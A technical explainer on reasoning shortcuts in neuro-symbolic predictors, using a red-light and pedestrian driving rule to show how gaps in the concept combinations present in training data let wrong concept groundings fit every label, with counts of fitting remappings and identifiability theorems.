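# Coverage of concept combinations in training data and the identifiability of symbol grounding

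## How a network learns concepts from labels and a rule

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with logical rules, which people write in advance. One family of these systems, *neuro-symbolic predictors*, works in two stages. A neural network first turns a raw input, such as a photograph, into *concepts*, which are discrete properties with human names, such as "red light present". A fixed rule then turns the concepts into the answer, or *label*. Engineers like this arrangement because most designs guarantee that the label complies with the rule, and because people can inspect the concepts behind a label to find out why the system chose it.

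The second advantage depends on the concepts meaning what their names suggest. Annotating every concept in every image is expensive, so the training data usually consist of only inputs and labels, and the network has to learn each concept indirectly, through the rule. The *grounding* of a learned concept is its meaning in practice, which is the set of real situations that make it fire. Naming an output "red light" does not make it fire for red lights. Training on labels and a rule may or may not be enough to do so, depending partly on which combinations of concept values the training data contain. If some are missing or rare, a wrong meaning can fit every example as well as the intended one.

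### From image to label

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a 2025 overview by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (revised version published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, July 2026), explains these systems with a small driving task. At its core, the task has two yes/no concepts, red light and pedestrian, and two labels, stop and go. The rule is to stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian.

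A *combination* assigns a value to every concept. If 1 means yes, 0 means no and the red light comes first, the four combinations are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). $K$ is the rule written as a logical formula, and $\beta$ is the same rule written as a function from combinations to labels. So $\beta(0,0)$ is go, and $\beta$ gives stop for the other three combinations. A *label class* is the set of all combinations that share a label. Here the stop class has three members and the go class has one.

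A prediction begins when a camera image $x$ enters the *concept extractor*, a neural network whose output amounts to a probability $p(c \mid x)$ for every combination $c$. Many extractors output one probability per concept and treat the concepts as independent given the image. Take an image for which the output is 0.9 for red light and 0.2 for pedestrian (the overview uses the same figures). Multiplying out gives 0.72 for (1,0), 0.18 for (1,1), 0.02 for (0,1) and 0.08 for (0,0). The rule then sorts these four numbers by label: stop collects 0.72 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.92, go gets the remaining 0.08, and the car stops. In general, the probability of a label is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations consistent with it:

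$$p(y \mid x; K) = \sum_{c \,:\, \beta(c) = y} p(c \mid x)$$

Training adjusts the weights of the extractor and leaves the rule alone. The objective is maximum likelihood: given a data set $D$ of images with their correct labels, find the weights that maximise the average log-probability of the correct label,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log p(y \mid x; K)$$

If the correct label for the image above is stop, the image contributes log 0.92, or about −0.08, to the sum. The best possible value is 0, which the extractor reaches by putting all its probability on members of the stop class.

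DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic programming language, computes this sum exactly. The semantic loss adds the negative logarithm of the sum as a penalty when training an ordinary classifier, and logic tensor networks replace the sum with a fuzzy-logic score for how nearly the rule holds. The three methods treat an undecided extractor differently. But *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows that an extractor that is certain of a single combination for every image is optimal for each of the three methods exactly when every combination it outputs belongs to the correct label class. Switching methods therefore does not remove the difficulty described next.

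### What the label leaves open

Exchange the two outputs in the example, so that the extractor gives 0.2 for red light and 0.9 for pedestrian. Stop still collects 0.92, and the training objective has the same value as before. The same holds for any other way of spreading 0.92 over the three members of the stop class. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, state the point generally: the likelihood of a label does not change with how probability is distributed among the combinations consistent with it, so maximising that likelihood cannot single out the true combination. A stop label carries the information that at least one of the two concepts is present and no information about which. (A go label does better in this particular task. Its class has a single member, so the label fixes both concepts.)

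The number of concept combinations that share a label grows quickly once concepts have more than two values. If the input is a pair of handwritten digits and the label is their sum, nine pairs give the label 10. A network could get the label right for all nine by always outputting (8,2), without having learned to read digits.

With independent concept probabilities, the training objective pushes a network in this position away from staying undecided. Call the two outputs $r$ for red light and $q$ for pedestrian. The probability of stop is then $1 - (1-r)(1-q)$, which reaches 1 only if $r$ or $q$ is itself 1. An extractor that outputs 0.5 for both gets 0.75, and further training improves on this by making it more certain of at least one concept. Which concept that is can depend almost entirely on the initial weights. At $r = 0.9$ and $q = 0.2$, a small increase in $r$ raises the probability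 of stop by 0.8 times that increase, compared with 0.1 times for $q$. The next update therefore mostly raises $r$, even if the photograph shows a pedestrian and no traffic light. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) makes the general point that, under the independence assumption, the model commits to one of several equally good readings with no evidence to prefer it, when the data would justify only an even spread over all of them.

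A wrong reading lowers the likelihood if it produces a wrong label on some other image. Whether this happens depends on which combinations of concepts the other images show.

### Where the data come from

Deciding whether a grounding is wrong requires an account of the right one. Marconato and colleagues (2023) gave a simple model of how the data arise, which later theory has largely kept. Every scene has true concept values $G$, which nobody records. These values, together with incidental features such as the weather or the colour of a pedestrian's coat, determine the image $X$. The rule determines the label $Y$ from $G$ alone. The training algorithm receives only $X$ and $Y$.

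The theory adds assumptions that are generous to the learner:

- The true concepts are recoverable from the input. Formally, the map from concepts and incidental features to images is invertible, so each image belongs to exactly one combination. A pedestrian who stands behind a parked van breaks this assumption.
- Each combination has exactly one label. A rule that allowed either stopping or slowing down for a pedestrian would break it.
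- The rule is correct, in the sense that no label in the data contradicts it. If a driver brakes for a fallen branch, the data contain a stop label for a scene whose true combination is (0,0), and the stop rule fails.

Papers often leave the third assumption unstated. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, state their version explicitly. They assume that the intended mapping from network outputs to concepts satisfies all the constraints, and their checking algorithm reports an error when it does not. The overview counts the first two assumptions as satisfied in many standard benchmarks, including a driving data set, which seems optimistic for street footage, where some objects block the view of others. But the assumptions are useful even where they are false, because they exclude hidden pedestrians, mistaken labels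 and bad rules from the analysis. The theory usually assumes unlimited data as well. If a wrong grounding still reaches the best possible objective under these conditions, noise and a shortage of examples cannot be the explanation.

By design, the theory does not fix the *support* of the training distribution, written $\text{supp}(G)$, which is the set of true combinations that have non-zero probability. Footage from a motorway might have the support {(0,0)}, since it shows neither traffic lights nor pedestrians. Footage from a town could contain all four combinations. A support that includes every possible combination is called *full coverage*. A combination belongs to the support however rare it is, so one that occurs once in a million frames counts, although a data set of ten thousand frames will probably not contain it.

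### Remappings, shortcuts and identifiability

A *remapping* is a function $\alpha$ from each true combination to the combination the trained extractor predicts for it. If the extractor's predictions are uncertain, or differ between images of the same combination, $\alpha(g)$ is its average output over all images whose true combination is $g$. The intended grounding corresponds to the identity, which maps every combination to itself. The table compares the identity with two other remappings for the stop rule.

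| True (red light, pedestrian) | Correct label | Identity | Swap | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | go | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| (0,1) | stop | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| (1,0) | stop | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) |
| (1,1) | stop | (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,0) |

The swap exchanges the two meanings. Under the merger, the "red light" concept fires for both red lights and pedestrians, and the "pedestrian" concept never fires. Applying the rule to any entry in the last three columns gives the correct label for its row. All three extractors therefore maximize the training objective, and no measurement of label accuracy can distinguish them.

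A *reasoning shortcut* is a remapping other than the identity that still gives the correct label on every combination in the training distribution. In symbols,

$$\alpha \neq \text{id} \quad \text{and} \quad \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \ \text{ for all } g \in \text{supp}(G)$$

This definition requires a correct label only on the support, but it compares the remapping with the identity on all combinations. An extractor therefore counts as having a shortcut even if it grounds every training combination correctly and goes wrong only on one that never occurred in training. The 2023 definition concerned extractors and their fit to the training set. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues defined shortcuts in terms of remappings instead, partly to include this case.

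People noticed reasoning shortcuts before there was a theory of them. The overview lists examples in neuro-symbolic work from 2018 onwards, and the name comes from an early 2023 paper on continual learning by some of the same researchers. Takemura and colleagues credit a later 2023 paper, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, with the first characterisation. That paper traces the shortcuts to four factors: the rule, the support, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor.

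A grounding is *identifiable* if it is the only one that reaches the best possible training objective, given unlimited data. For the stop rule, the intended grounding is not identifiable, even with full coverage and otherwise ideal conditions. The combination (0,0) must map to itself because it is the only one with its label. Each of the three stop combinations can map to any of the three, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings get every label right, and 26 of them are shortcuts. More generally, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) conclude in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* that if the extractor can represent any remapping and the data contain every combination, labels alone recover the concepts only when each label has a single combination behind it. They add that this is seldom the case in neuro-symbolic tasks.

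The number of shortcuts can change in two ways when the "if" clause doesn't hold. Gaps in the support can add shortcuts but never remove them, because each missing combination gives a wrong remapping one fewer condition to meet. An extractor that cannot represent every remapping reduces the number, sometimes by a lot. Most questions about coverage concern how these two effects interact.

### Why the meaning matters when the labels are right

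According to the overview, a shortcut does no harm if the system only needs to produce correct labels and the rule and the kind of street stay the same. The car with the merged concept still stops for pedestrians every time.

Trouble starts when someone uses the concepts for another purpose. In the standard example, from the 2023 analysis, the trained extractor is reused in an autonomous ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. When a pedestrian steps onto the road, an extractor that follows the merger in the table outputs (1,0), meaning a red light and no pedestrian. In an emergency, the new rule turns that output into go. The swap leads to the same error in this scene. It also makes the ambulance wait at a red light with nobody on the crossing, because there the extractor outputs a pedestrian. A test of the original car that checks only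 labels can't reveal either fault, however many images it uses.

This is a thought experiment, but it resembles an ordinary engineering decision, since reusing a trained extractor under a new rule is one of the selling points of neuro-symbolic predictors. A milder version of the problem can occur when engineers train the same extractor further on an extended task. If they add stop signs, which also require the vehicle to stop, the network can represent them with the same "red light" concept that already covers pedestrians.

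A merged concept can make explanations wrong even if it is never reused. When the car with the merged concept stops for a pedestrian, the record of its reasoning lists a red light as the cause, so an engineer who relies on that record will look for a fault in the wrong place or conclude that there is none. Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system has some property, has the same weakness. An engineer could easily prove that the ambulance always stops when its learned concept "pedestrian" is active, because its rule requires this whether or not there is an emergency. But under the merger that concept never activates, so the proof remains valid even when the ambulance drives at a person.

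## How a missing combination lets a wrong grounding fit every example

The swap and the merger give the correct label for all four combinations of the stop rule, so they fit any footage. Most wrong groundings give the wrong label for at least one combination. For example, an extractor's "red light" output might work as intended while its "pedestrian" output is always 0. On an empty road it outputs (0,0), and the car correctly goes. At a red light, with or without a pedestrian, it outputs (1,0), and the car correctly stops. It fails only when there is a pedestrian on the road and no red light, because it outputs (0,0) and the car drives on.

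Now suppose the training footage comes from a town where people cross only when traffic has a red light. The footage lacks the scene that would expose the fault, so this extractor does as perfectly on the training objective as the intended one, even though it has no working pedestrian detector.

### Distinguishing combinations

A combination $g$ is a *distinguishing combination* for a remapping $\alpha$ if the remapping leads to a wrong label there:

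$$\beta(\alpha(g)) \neq \beta(g)$$

The name is not standard, but the test simply reverses the definition of a reasoning shortcut. It applies the rule to the extractor's output for a true combination and compares the result with the correct label. If the pedestrian output never fires, the extractor maps the true combination (0,1) to (0,0), so the rule gives go when the correct label is stop. The other three combinations still get the correct label, so (0,1) is the only distinguishing combination for this remapping.

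One distinguishing combination in the support is enough to rule a remapping out. If it accounts for some share of the images, an extractor that follows the remapping with certainty gives the correct label probability 0 on that share. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, and so is the average. The extractor can soften the penalty by being less certain, but it still misses the best possible value, which requires probability 1 on the correct label for practically every image. (This argument assumes unlimited data.)

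Write $D(\alpha)$ for the set of all distinguishing combinations of $\alpha$. A remapping fits the training distribution if and only if $D(\alpha)$ and the support have no member in common. At the symbolic level, where each true combination maps to a single predicted one, the intended grounding is therefore identifiable exactly when

$$D(\alpha) \cap \text{supp}(G) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every learnable } \alpha \neq \text{id}$$

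The training data must include at least one distinguishing combination for every wrong remapping that the extractor can learn. A restricted extractor can learn fewer wrong remappings, so the data has fewer to rule out.

This is a restatement of a counting theorem from the 2023 analysis by Marconato and colleagues. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of learnable remappings, the number of them that reach the best objective is

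$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\left\{ \bigwedge_{g \in \text{supp}(G)} \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \right\}$$

The expression in braces is a list of conditions joined by "and", one for each combination in the support. A remapping adds 1 to the total if it meets every condition and 0 otherwise. The identity always meets them all, so the total is at least 1, and each additional 1 comes from a shortcut. The total is exactly 1 if and only if the support contains a distinguishing combination for every wrong remapping.

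*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) had already observed that whether wrong concepts can fit every training example depends on the structure of both the rule and the data. In the condition above, the rule determines $D(\alpha)$ for each remapping, and the data determine the support.

### What more data can do

Adding concept combinations to the training data can remove shortcuts but cannot create them, and the reverse holds for leaving combinations out. Takemura and colleagues prove a similar result for logical constraints. Their repair procedure adds constraints that tie a network output to its intended concept. Each added constraint removes at least one wrong mapping and keeps the intended one.

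The intended grounding fits every example only because the rule is correct. Labels that break the rule, such as a stop for a fallen branch, can rule out the intended grounding too.

Adding frames of combinations the training data already contains does not change which groundings fit at this level, because each combination imposes one condition however often it occurs. Even with ten million more frames of pedestrians at red lights, the extractor whose pedestrian output never fires would fit as well as before.

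Some wrong remappings give the right label on every combination, so even full coverage cannot rule them out. Marconato and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with the parity of three bits, where the label records whether the number of ones is odd. They gave the network the true bits as input, so it had nothing to perceive, and trained it on all eight combinations. Four combinations produce each label, so an unrestricted network has $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ remappings that get every label right, and all but one are shortcuts. For each of three training methods (DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and logic tensor networks), they collected 30 models with a likelihood of at least 0.95. All 90 had learned a shortcut, which is roughly what one would expect if training selected among the 65,536 candidates at random.

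Training data can also rule out every swap of two concepts and still allow a wrong grounding, so checking only for swaps is not enough. In an example adapted from Takemura and colleagues, a single network reads two images of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and the label is the second digit minus the first, modulo 3. The pair (0,1) has the label 1. If the network has swapped any two of the three digits, it predicts 2 for this pair, so (0,1) is a distinguishing combination for all three possible swaps. But if the network reads every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2 and every 2 as 0, both digits shift by the same amount modulo 3, and it still predicts the correct label for all nine pairs.

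The training objective also does nothing to preserve a correct grounding once the model has learned it. In the experiments of *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, DeepProbLog learned good concepts on a first task, then quickly lost them while learning a second. Its new concepts gave high accuracy on both the second task and the stored examples replayed from the first, so replaying those examples could not preserve the original concepts.

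### Red lights and pedestrians, worked through

With two yes/no concepts, the candidate groundings are few enough to list and check one by one. Suppose each of the two concept outputs is one of six things: always off, always on, on when there is a red light, on when there is no red light, on when there is a pedestrian, or on when there is no pedestrian. That makes 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of outputs. The counts below come from checking all 36 by hand, not from a published source.

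This family excludes the earlier table's merger, whose "red light" output responds to two factors at once. A small family makes the effect of the support easy to see.

The empty road, (0,0), does most of the work. Its label is go, so both outputs must be off there. An output that is always on, or that fires when something is absent, breaks this requirement. Only three of the six options remain for each output (off, red light, pedestrian), so (0,0) is a distinguishing combination for 27 of the 36 pairs and leaves nine. One of the nine has both outputs permanently off. It predicts go for everything and fails on the first stop label. The table lists the other eight and shows which of them fit four different supports, all of which include the empty road. The columns are:

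- A: red lights and pedestrians always occur together or not at all, so the support is {(0,0), (1,1)}.
- B: pedestrians appear only at red lights, so the support is {(0,0), (1,0), (1,1)}.
- C: red lights and pedestrians each appear alone but never together, so the support is {(0,0), (0,1), (1,0)}.
- D: full coverage.

| "Red light" output fires for | "Pedestrian" output fires for | Distinguishing combination | A | B | C | D |
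|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red lights | pedestrians | none (intended) | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| pedestrians | red lights | none (swap) | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| red lights | nothing | (0,1) | fits | fits | fails | fails |
| nothing | red lights | (0,1) | fits | fits | fails | fails |
| red lights | red lights | (0,1) | fits | fits | fails | fails |
| pedestrians | nothing | (1,0) | fits | fails | fails | fails |
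| nothing | pedestrians | (1,0) | fits | fails | fails | fails |
| pedestrians | pedestrians | (1,0) | fits | fails | fails | fails |
| **Pairs that fit** | | | **8** | **5** | **2** | **2** |

If red lights and pedestrians always appear together, the system gets every label right as long as either output detects one of them and the other output is off on an empty road. Frames with a red light and no pedestrian rule out the three pairs in which neither output detects red lights, and frames with a pedestrian and no red light rule out the three in which neither detects pedestrians. Only the intended grounding and the swap remain.

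Frames that show a red light and a pedestrian together contribute almost nothing. The combination (1,1) rules out only the pair with both outputs off, and any other stop scene also rules out that pair. If a camera recorded red lights and empty roads but no pedestrians, the same five pairs would fit as in column B, so showing the network many pedestrians at red lights teaches it no more about pedestrians than showing it none.

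The swap fits in every column because the rule treats the two concepts symmetrically. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* uses the term *confusion set* for combinations that can be turned into one another by relabelling the concepts without changing the label, as (0,1) and (1,0) can here. More labelled footage would not rule out the swap, but a change to the rule or some concept annotations could.

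The wrong pairs in the table also differ in when they cause errors after training. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) notes that shortcuts harm performance on data unlike the training data. The swap causes errors only under a new rule, such as the ambulance's. The three shortcuts in column B whose distinguishing combination is (0,1) cause errors even under the original rule, without any reuse of the concepts. A car with any of these three will drive on when a pedestrian steps out and there is no red light, which is the combination missing from training.

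Trained networks do learn such groundings. In the same 2023 work, Marconato and colleagues trained networks to add two handwritten digits but included only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. They scored labels and concepts by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The semantic loss scored 99.3 on labels but 0.2 on concepts, and logic tensor networks scored 98.1 and 0.3. DeepProbLog's concept score was just as bad, but its label score was only 85.1, so it is a weaker example of a wrong grounding that fits all the data. When the researchers trained networks of the same restricted kind on all 100 pairs, none of the models that reached a near-optimal likelihood had a shortcut.

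### Values, combinations, correlations and impossibilities

People who say that a data set "covers" red lights and pedestrians may mean several different things, and the running example separates them.

The weakest meaning of coverage is *marginal coverage*, where each concept takes each of its values somewhere in the data. Some frames have a red light and some don't, and likewise for pedestrians. All four supports in the table have marginal coverage, yet the number of fitting pairs ranges from 8 to 2. Even the exact frequencies of the values don't determine how many pairs fit. Suppose one data set is half (0,0) and half (1,1), and another is half (0,1) and half (1,0). In both, half the frames show a red light and half show a pedestrian, so a count of how many frames contain each concept, the kind of statistic data sets usually come with, can't distinguish them. The first leaves 8 of the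 36 pairs. The second leaves 19, because every label in it is stop and an output that is always on satisfies them all.

*Joint coverage* is full when every combination occurs. In the example, full coverage still leaves two pairs, so it is not sufficient to narrow them to one. It isn't necessary for narrowing them to two either, since column C does so without (1,1). The other three combinations are all needed. Dropping (0,1) or (1,0) from full coverage raises the count to 5, and dropping (0,0) raises it to 17. Columns B and C both have three of the four combinations, so the number of combinations is a poor measure of a data set, at least when the extractor is as limited as this one.

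*Correlation* is distinct from missing combinations, because concepts can be strongly correlated even when every combination is present. Suppose 49% of frames are (0,0), 49% are (1,1), and (0,1) and (1,0) have 1% each. The correlation between red lights and pedestrians is 0.96, but every combination appears, so with unlimited data only the intended grounding and the swap reach the best objective. Now suppose 50% of frames are (0,0), 49% are (1,0) and 1% are (1,1). The correlation is only about 0.10, but five pairs fit perfectly because (0,1) is missing.

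So the size of a correlation is a bad guide to which groundings are identifiable, although it matters in practice. In the data set with the 0.96 correlation, an extractor whose pedestrian output never fires gets 99% of the labels right, and an engineer could easily mistake the remaining 1% for noise. If two yes/no concepts both vary and have zero correlation, they are independent, and all four combinations occur. With three concepts, zero correlation between every pair doesn't guarantee that all eight combinations occur. Suppose two concepts are independent and each is on half the time, and the third is on exactly when one of them is on but not both. Each pair is then uncorrelated, but four of the eight combinations never occur.

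This also distinguishes reasoning shortcuts from the better-known shortcuts in machine learning, in which a classifier relies on a spurious correlation, such as a watermark that appears mostly on images of one class. Breaking the correlation removes the benefit of that kind of shortcut. In the parity task, however, the 65,535 shortcuts would still fit even if all eight combinations appeared equally often, which would leave no correlation between any of the bits.

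Finally, some combinations are missing because they cannot occur. If a crossing has a gate that opens to pedestrians only while the traffic has a red light, the combination (0,1) is impossible. The support is then the one in column B, and the same five pairs fit. Training is the same whether a combination is impossible or the camera crew never filmed it.

At the gated crossing, however, the scene in which failing to report a pedestrian would cause a wrong label never occurs, so the car is safe there. For the same reason, nobody can film that scene, so labels from such crossings can never rule this grounding out. The grounding is still wrong in scenes that do occur, since it reports no pedestrian when one is in plain view at a red light. All four wrong pairs in column B misreport at least one concept in some possible frame.

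In column A, if red lights and pedestrians really were inseparable, four of the eight pairs would output the correct value of both concepts in every possible frame: the intended one, the swap, and the two in which both outputs detect the same thing. Even annotating both concepts in every image would not distinguish these four. Whether the last three count as wrong depends on the definition. Under the definition in the overview by Marconato and colleagues, they are shortcuts because they differ from the identity on (0,1) and (1,0). The overview also describes a 2025 analysis by He and Li that counts only shortcuts that cause concept errors on the training distribution, and by that standard these three are harmless. The second standard seems reasonable if the missing combinations are impossible, but much less so if they just haven't turned up yet, and you can't tell from the data set which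 is the case.

### Checking a task in advance

Engineers can in principle check the condition before training, because it involves only the rule, the support and the set of learnable remappings. However, checking by brute force quickly becomes infeasible. With $k$ yes/no concepts there are $2^k$ combinations and $(2^k)^{2^k}$ remappings, which is 256 remappings for two concepts, about 17 million for three and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for four.

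Marconato and colleagues' overview describes a program, countrss, that avoids the listing. It writes the conditions as one logical formula whose solutions correspond to the remappings that fit, then estimates how many there are with an approximate counter. The overview's example uses the stop rule and agrees with the table. The swap is a solution, but the pedestrian output that never fires is not, because it gives wrong labels on some combinations. To keep the formula manageable, countrss assumes that the extractor handles the concepts separately, so its estimate can be far too low for a network without that restriction.

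Takemura and colleagues ask only whether any shortcut exists, and their program returns its result with a proof of correctness. They show that this problem is coNP-complete, so no method is likely to solve every large case quickly. Their analysis concentrates on one-to-one mappings, in which no two network outputs share a concept. They acknowledge that this can leave out some shortcuts, though their program can also search the other mappings. The running example suggests that the restriction can matter, because only the first two rows of the table are one-to-one. A check limited to these mappings would find two fitting pairs for each of the four supports and miss the silent pedestrian output.

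Any check of this kind also requires knowing which combinations the data contain. Benchmark designers know this because they chose the combinations, but in ordinary footage nobody has recorded the true concepts. They can't be inferred from the labels either, because all four supports in the table produce a mixture of stop and go, possibly in identical proportions. Someone therefore has to annotate the concepts in a sample of the stop frames, which is a small amount of the work that training from labels was supposed to avoid.

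## What the identifiability theorems require of the support

The condition above requires the data to contain a distinguishing combination for every learnable wrong remapping. It treats an extractor as a table with one entry per combination, but a real extractor takes images and can spread its probability over several combinations for a single image. Two theorems extend the condition to such extractors. Both consider which combinations are in the support, but not how often each occurs.

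### From images to tables

The counting formula given earlier is Theorem 2 in the 2023 analysis by Marconato and colleagues. It gives the number of optimal *deterministic* extractors, which assign each image a single combination with probability 1, by counting the remappings that fit the support. The proof assumes that each image belongs to exactly one combination and that each combination has exactly one label.

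Most of the proof connects extractors, which act on images, to remappings, which act on combinations. If an extractor gave the correct label a probability below 1 on a noticeable share of the images whose true combination is (0,1), a pedestrian and no red light, its average over all such images would also be below 1. So an extractor is optimal on the images exactly when its average behaviour is optimal on each combination in the support. If the average output for (0,1) puts all its probability on one combination, say (1,0), the extractor must output (1,0) for practically every image of this kind, because an average of probabilities equals 1 only if practically every term equals 1. Each deterministic remapping therefore corresponds to exactly one extractor on the training images, so counting remappings is the same as counting extractors.

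The support enters at a single point, the list of conditions that a remapping must meet, one for each combination in the data.

### Extractors that hedge

The count leaves out extractors that are not deterministic, and there can be many of them. Under the stop rule, an extractor could give an image of a lone pedestrian 0.6 for (0,1) and 0.4 for (1,0), and stop would still have probability 1. Marconato and colleagues prove that for methods based on probabilistic logic, such as DeepProbLog, any mixture of optimal groundings is itself optimal. Two deterministic optima therefore produce infinitely many others. Not every system can reach them: an extractor that treats the concepts as independent cannot represent most of these mixtures, and logic tensor networks mark them down. (For an even split between (1,0) and (0,1), the usual fuzzy "or" gives a score of 0.75 out of 1.)

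*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* proves that ruling out the deterministic shortcuts also rules out the hedging ones, given one further condition. If the count of deterministic shortcuts is zero and the layer that applies the rule satisfies *extremality*, every model that reaches maximum likelihood has the intended grounding. The paper treats a harder problem in which the network also learns the rule. The learned concepts then have no names, so success means recovering them up to a reordering of the concepts and a relabelling of their values. When the rule is fixed in advance, the paper's count reduces to the one from 2023. The overview by Marconato and colleagues states the theorem for this case, with the identity as the target.

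Extremality concerns any two combinations $c$ and $c'$ that lead to different labels. Write $\beta(\cdot)_y$ for the probability that the rule layer gives to label $y$, and let the extractor put probability $\lambda$ on $c$ and $1-\lambda$ on $c'$, with $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. The condition is

$$\max_y \beta(\lambda c + (1-\lambda) c')_y \;<\; \max\Big(\max_y \beta(c)_y,\ \max_y \beta(c')_y\Big)$$

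In words, hedging between combinations with different labels always produces a less confident label than committing to the better of the two.

Suppose an extractor is unsure whether a traffic light is red, and gives probability 0.7 to the combination (1,0), whose label is stop, and 0.3 to (0,0), whose label is go. Adding up probabilities by label, as DeepProbLog does, gives stop 0.7 and go 0.3. Either combination alone would give its label probability 1. Any split between the two keeps the highest label probability below 1, so this rule layer satisfies extremality.

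A layer that rounds would instead give probability 1 to whichever label has more than half of the total, so the same hedge would get a perfect score for stop. The theorem fails for such a layer because, even if the identity were the only deterministic remapping left, an extractor that always put 0.7 on the true combination and 0.3 on another one would also reach the maximum. The inequality therefore has to be strict. The February 2025 version of *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* prints "less than or equal", which the rounding layer also satisfies, since both sides are 1. The overview by Marconato and colleagues has the strict version and reports that it holds for probabilistic logic, the semantic loss, and logic tensor networks with standard fuzzy operators.

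The zero count excludes hedges inside a label class, like the 0.6 and 0.4 for the lone pedestrian, and extremality plays no part in this. Suppose a class had a second member that the extractor could give some probability to, and the extractor could represent every remapping. Then always mapping the true combination to that second member would be a deterministic shortcut, and the count would not be zero.

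The assumption that each combination has one label is also essential. For example, a single concept might have three values: amber light, red light and roadworks. Drivers always stop for red, always slow down for roadworks, and do either equally often at amber. No deterministic remapping other than the identity reproduces these labels. But an extractor that assigns every amber light a probability of 0.5 for red and 0.5 for roadworks reproduces them exactly without ever recognising amber. Marconato and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that, without the one-label assumption, some optima may not be mixtures of deterministic ones, and that in some tasks none are.

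### On the support or everywhere?

The theorem's two statements have conclusions of different scope. In the overview, the trained extractor agrees with the true one on almost every image in the support of the training distribution, but *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* defines success over all concept combinations.

If an extractor can represent every remapping, the theorem's hypothesis can hold only under full coverage, where "on the support" and "everywhere" mean the same thing. When a combination is missing from the data, such an extractor can map it to anything without penalty, and every choice except the correct one counts as a shortcut under the overview's definition. The number of shortcuts is then above zero, so the theorem does not apply.

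A restricted extractor can bring the count to zero even when some combinations are missing. The only remapping left is then the identity, on the missing combinations as well as the observed ones. But the result for the missing combinations comes entirely from the restriction, so it requires the restriction to hold for images of a kind the network has never seen.

### The count for a free extractor

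Call an extractor *free* if it can represent every remapping. Its shortcuts are easy to count, because one can fill in the table of a remapping one row at a time. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of all combinations and $\mathcal{C}_y$ the label class of $y$. If the data contain $g$, the entry $\alpha(g)$ must lie in the label class of $g$, so there are $|\mathcal{C}_{\beta(g)}|$ options. If they do not contain it, any of the $|\mathcal{C}|$ combinations will do. No choice affects another, so the numbers multiply:

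$$N = \prod_{g \in \text{supp}(G)} |\mathcal{C}_{\beta(g)}| \;\times\; |\mathcal{C}|^{\,|\mathcal{C}| - |\text{supp}(G)|}$$

The 2023 analysis by Marconato and colleagues gives the formula for full coverage, $\prod_y |\mathcal{C}_y|^{|\mathcal{C}_y|}$. The factor for unseen combinations is not in their paper but follows from the same argument.

Suppose the footage for the stop rule shows only empty roads and scenes with both a red light and a pedestrian. The empty road has one option, the scene with both has three, and the two unseen combinations have four each, so 1 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 remappings fit. With full coverage, 27 fit. Filming the two missing combinations therefore reduces the number of shortcuts from 47 to 26.

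The table applies the formula to the stop rule and to two other rules for a pair of yes/no concepts. Exclusive or (XOR) gives the label 1 if exactly one of the concepts is 1. Under the rule $Y = 2C_1 + C_2$, the label is the two-digit binary number formed by the two values, so there are four labels, 0 to 3.

| Combinations in the data | $C_1$ or $C_2$ (stop rule) | XOR | $2C_1 + C_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
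| (0,0) | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| (0,0), (1,1) | 48 | 64 | 16 |
| (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| all four | 27 | 16 | 1 |

With no data, 256 remappings would fit. Each new combination in the data multiplies the number that fit by the size of its label class divided by four. Under the stop rule, this factor is one quarter for the empty road and three quarters for any stop scene, regardless of what the data already contain.

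A free extractor faces four separate problems, one for each kind of scene, and a correct answer to one places no condition on the others. It can learn to recognise a red light on an empty crossing and still output "pedestrian, no red light" when both are present, since the label is stop either way. For the same reason, the two supports with three combinations each leave 36 extractors, whereas in the earlier family of 36 output pairs, one left five pairs and the other left two. Each output in that family responded to at most one factor, so it had to be the same in any two scenes where that factor was the same.

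A free extractor is therefore guaranteed to ground a seen combination correctly only if its label class has no other members. Under the stop rule, only the empty road meets this condition, so no amount or variety of stop footage can determine the grounding of any stop scene.

The size of a label class depends on the rule, not on the data. In footage with only empty roads and scenes with both a red light and a pedestrian, each label occurs with exactly one true combination. A person who knew this could infer both concepts from the label, but the training objective does not include this information. For a stop label, (1,0) and (0,1) satisfy the objective as well as (1,1) does, so the network can output them even though no training image shows them.

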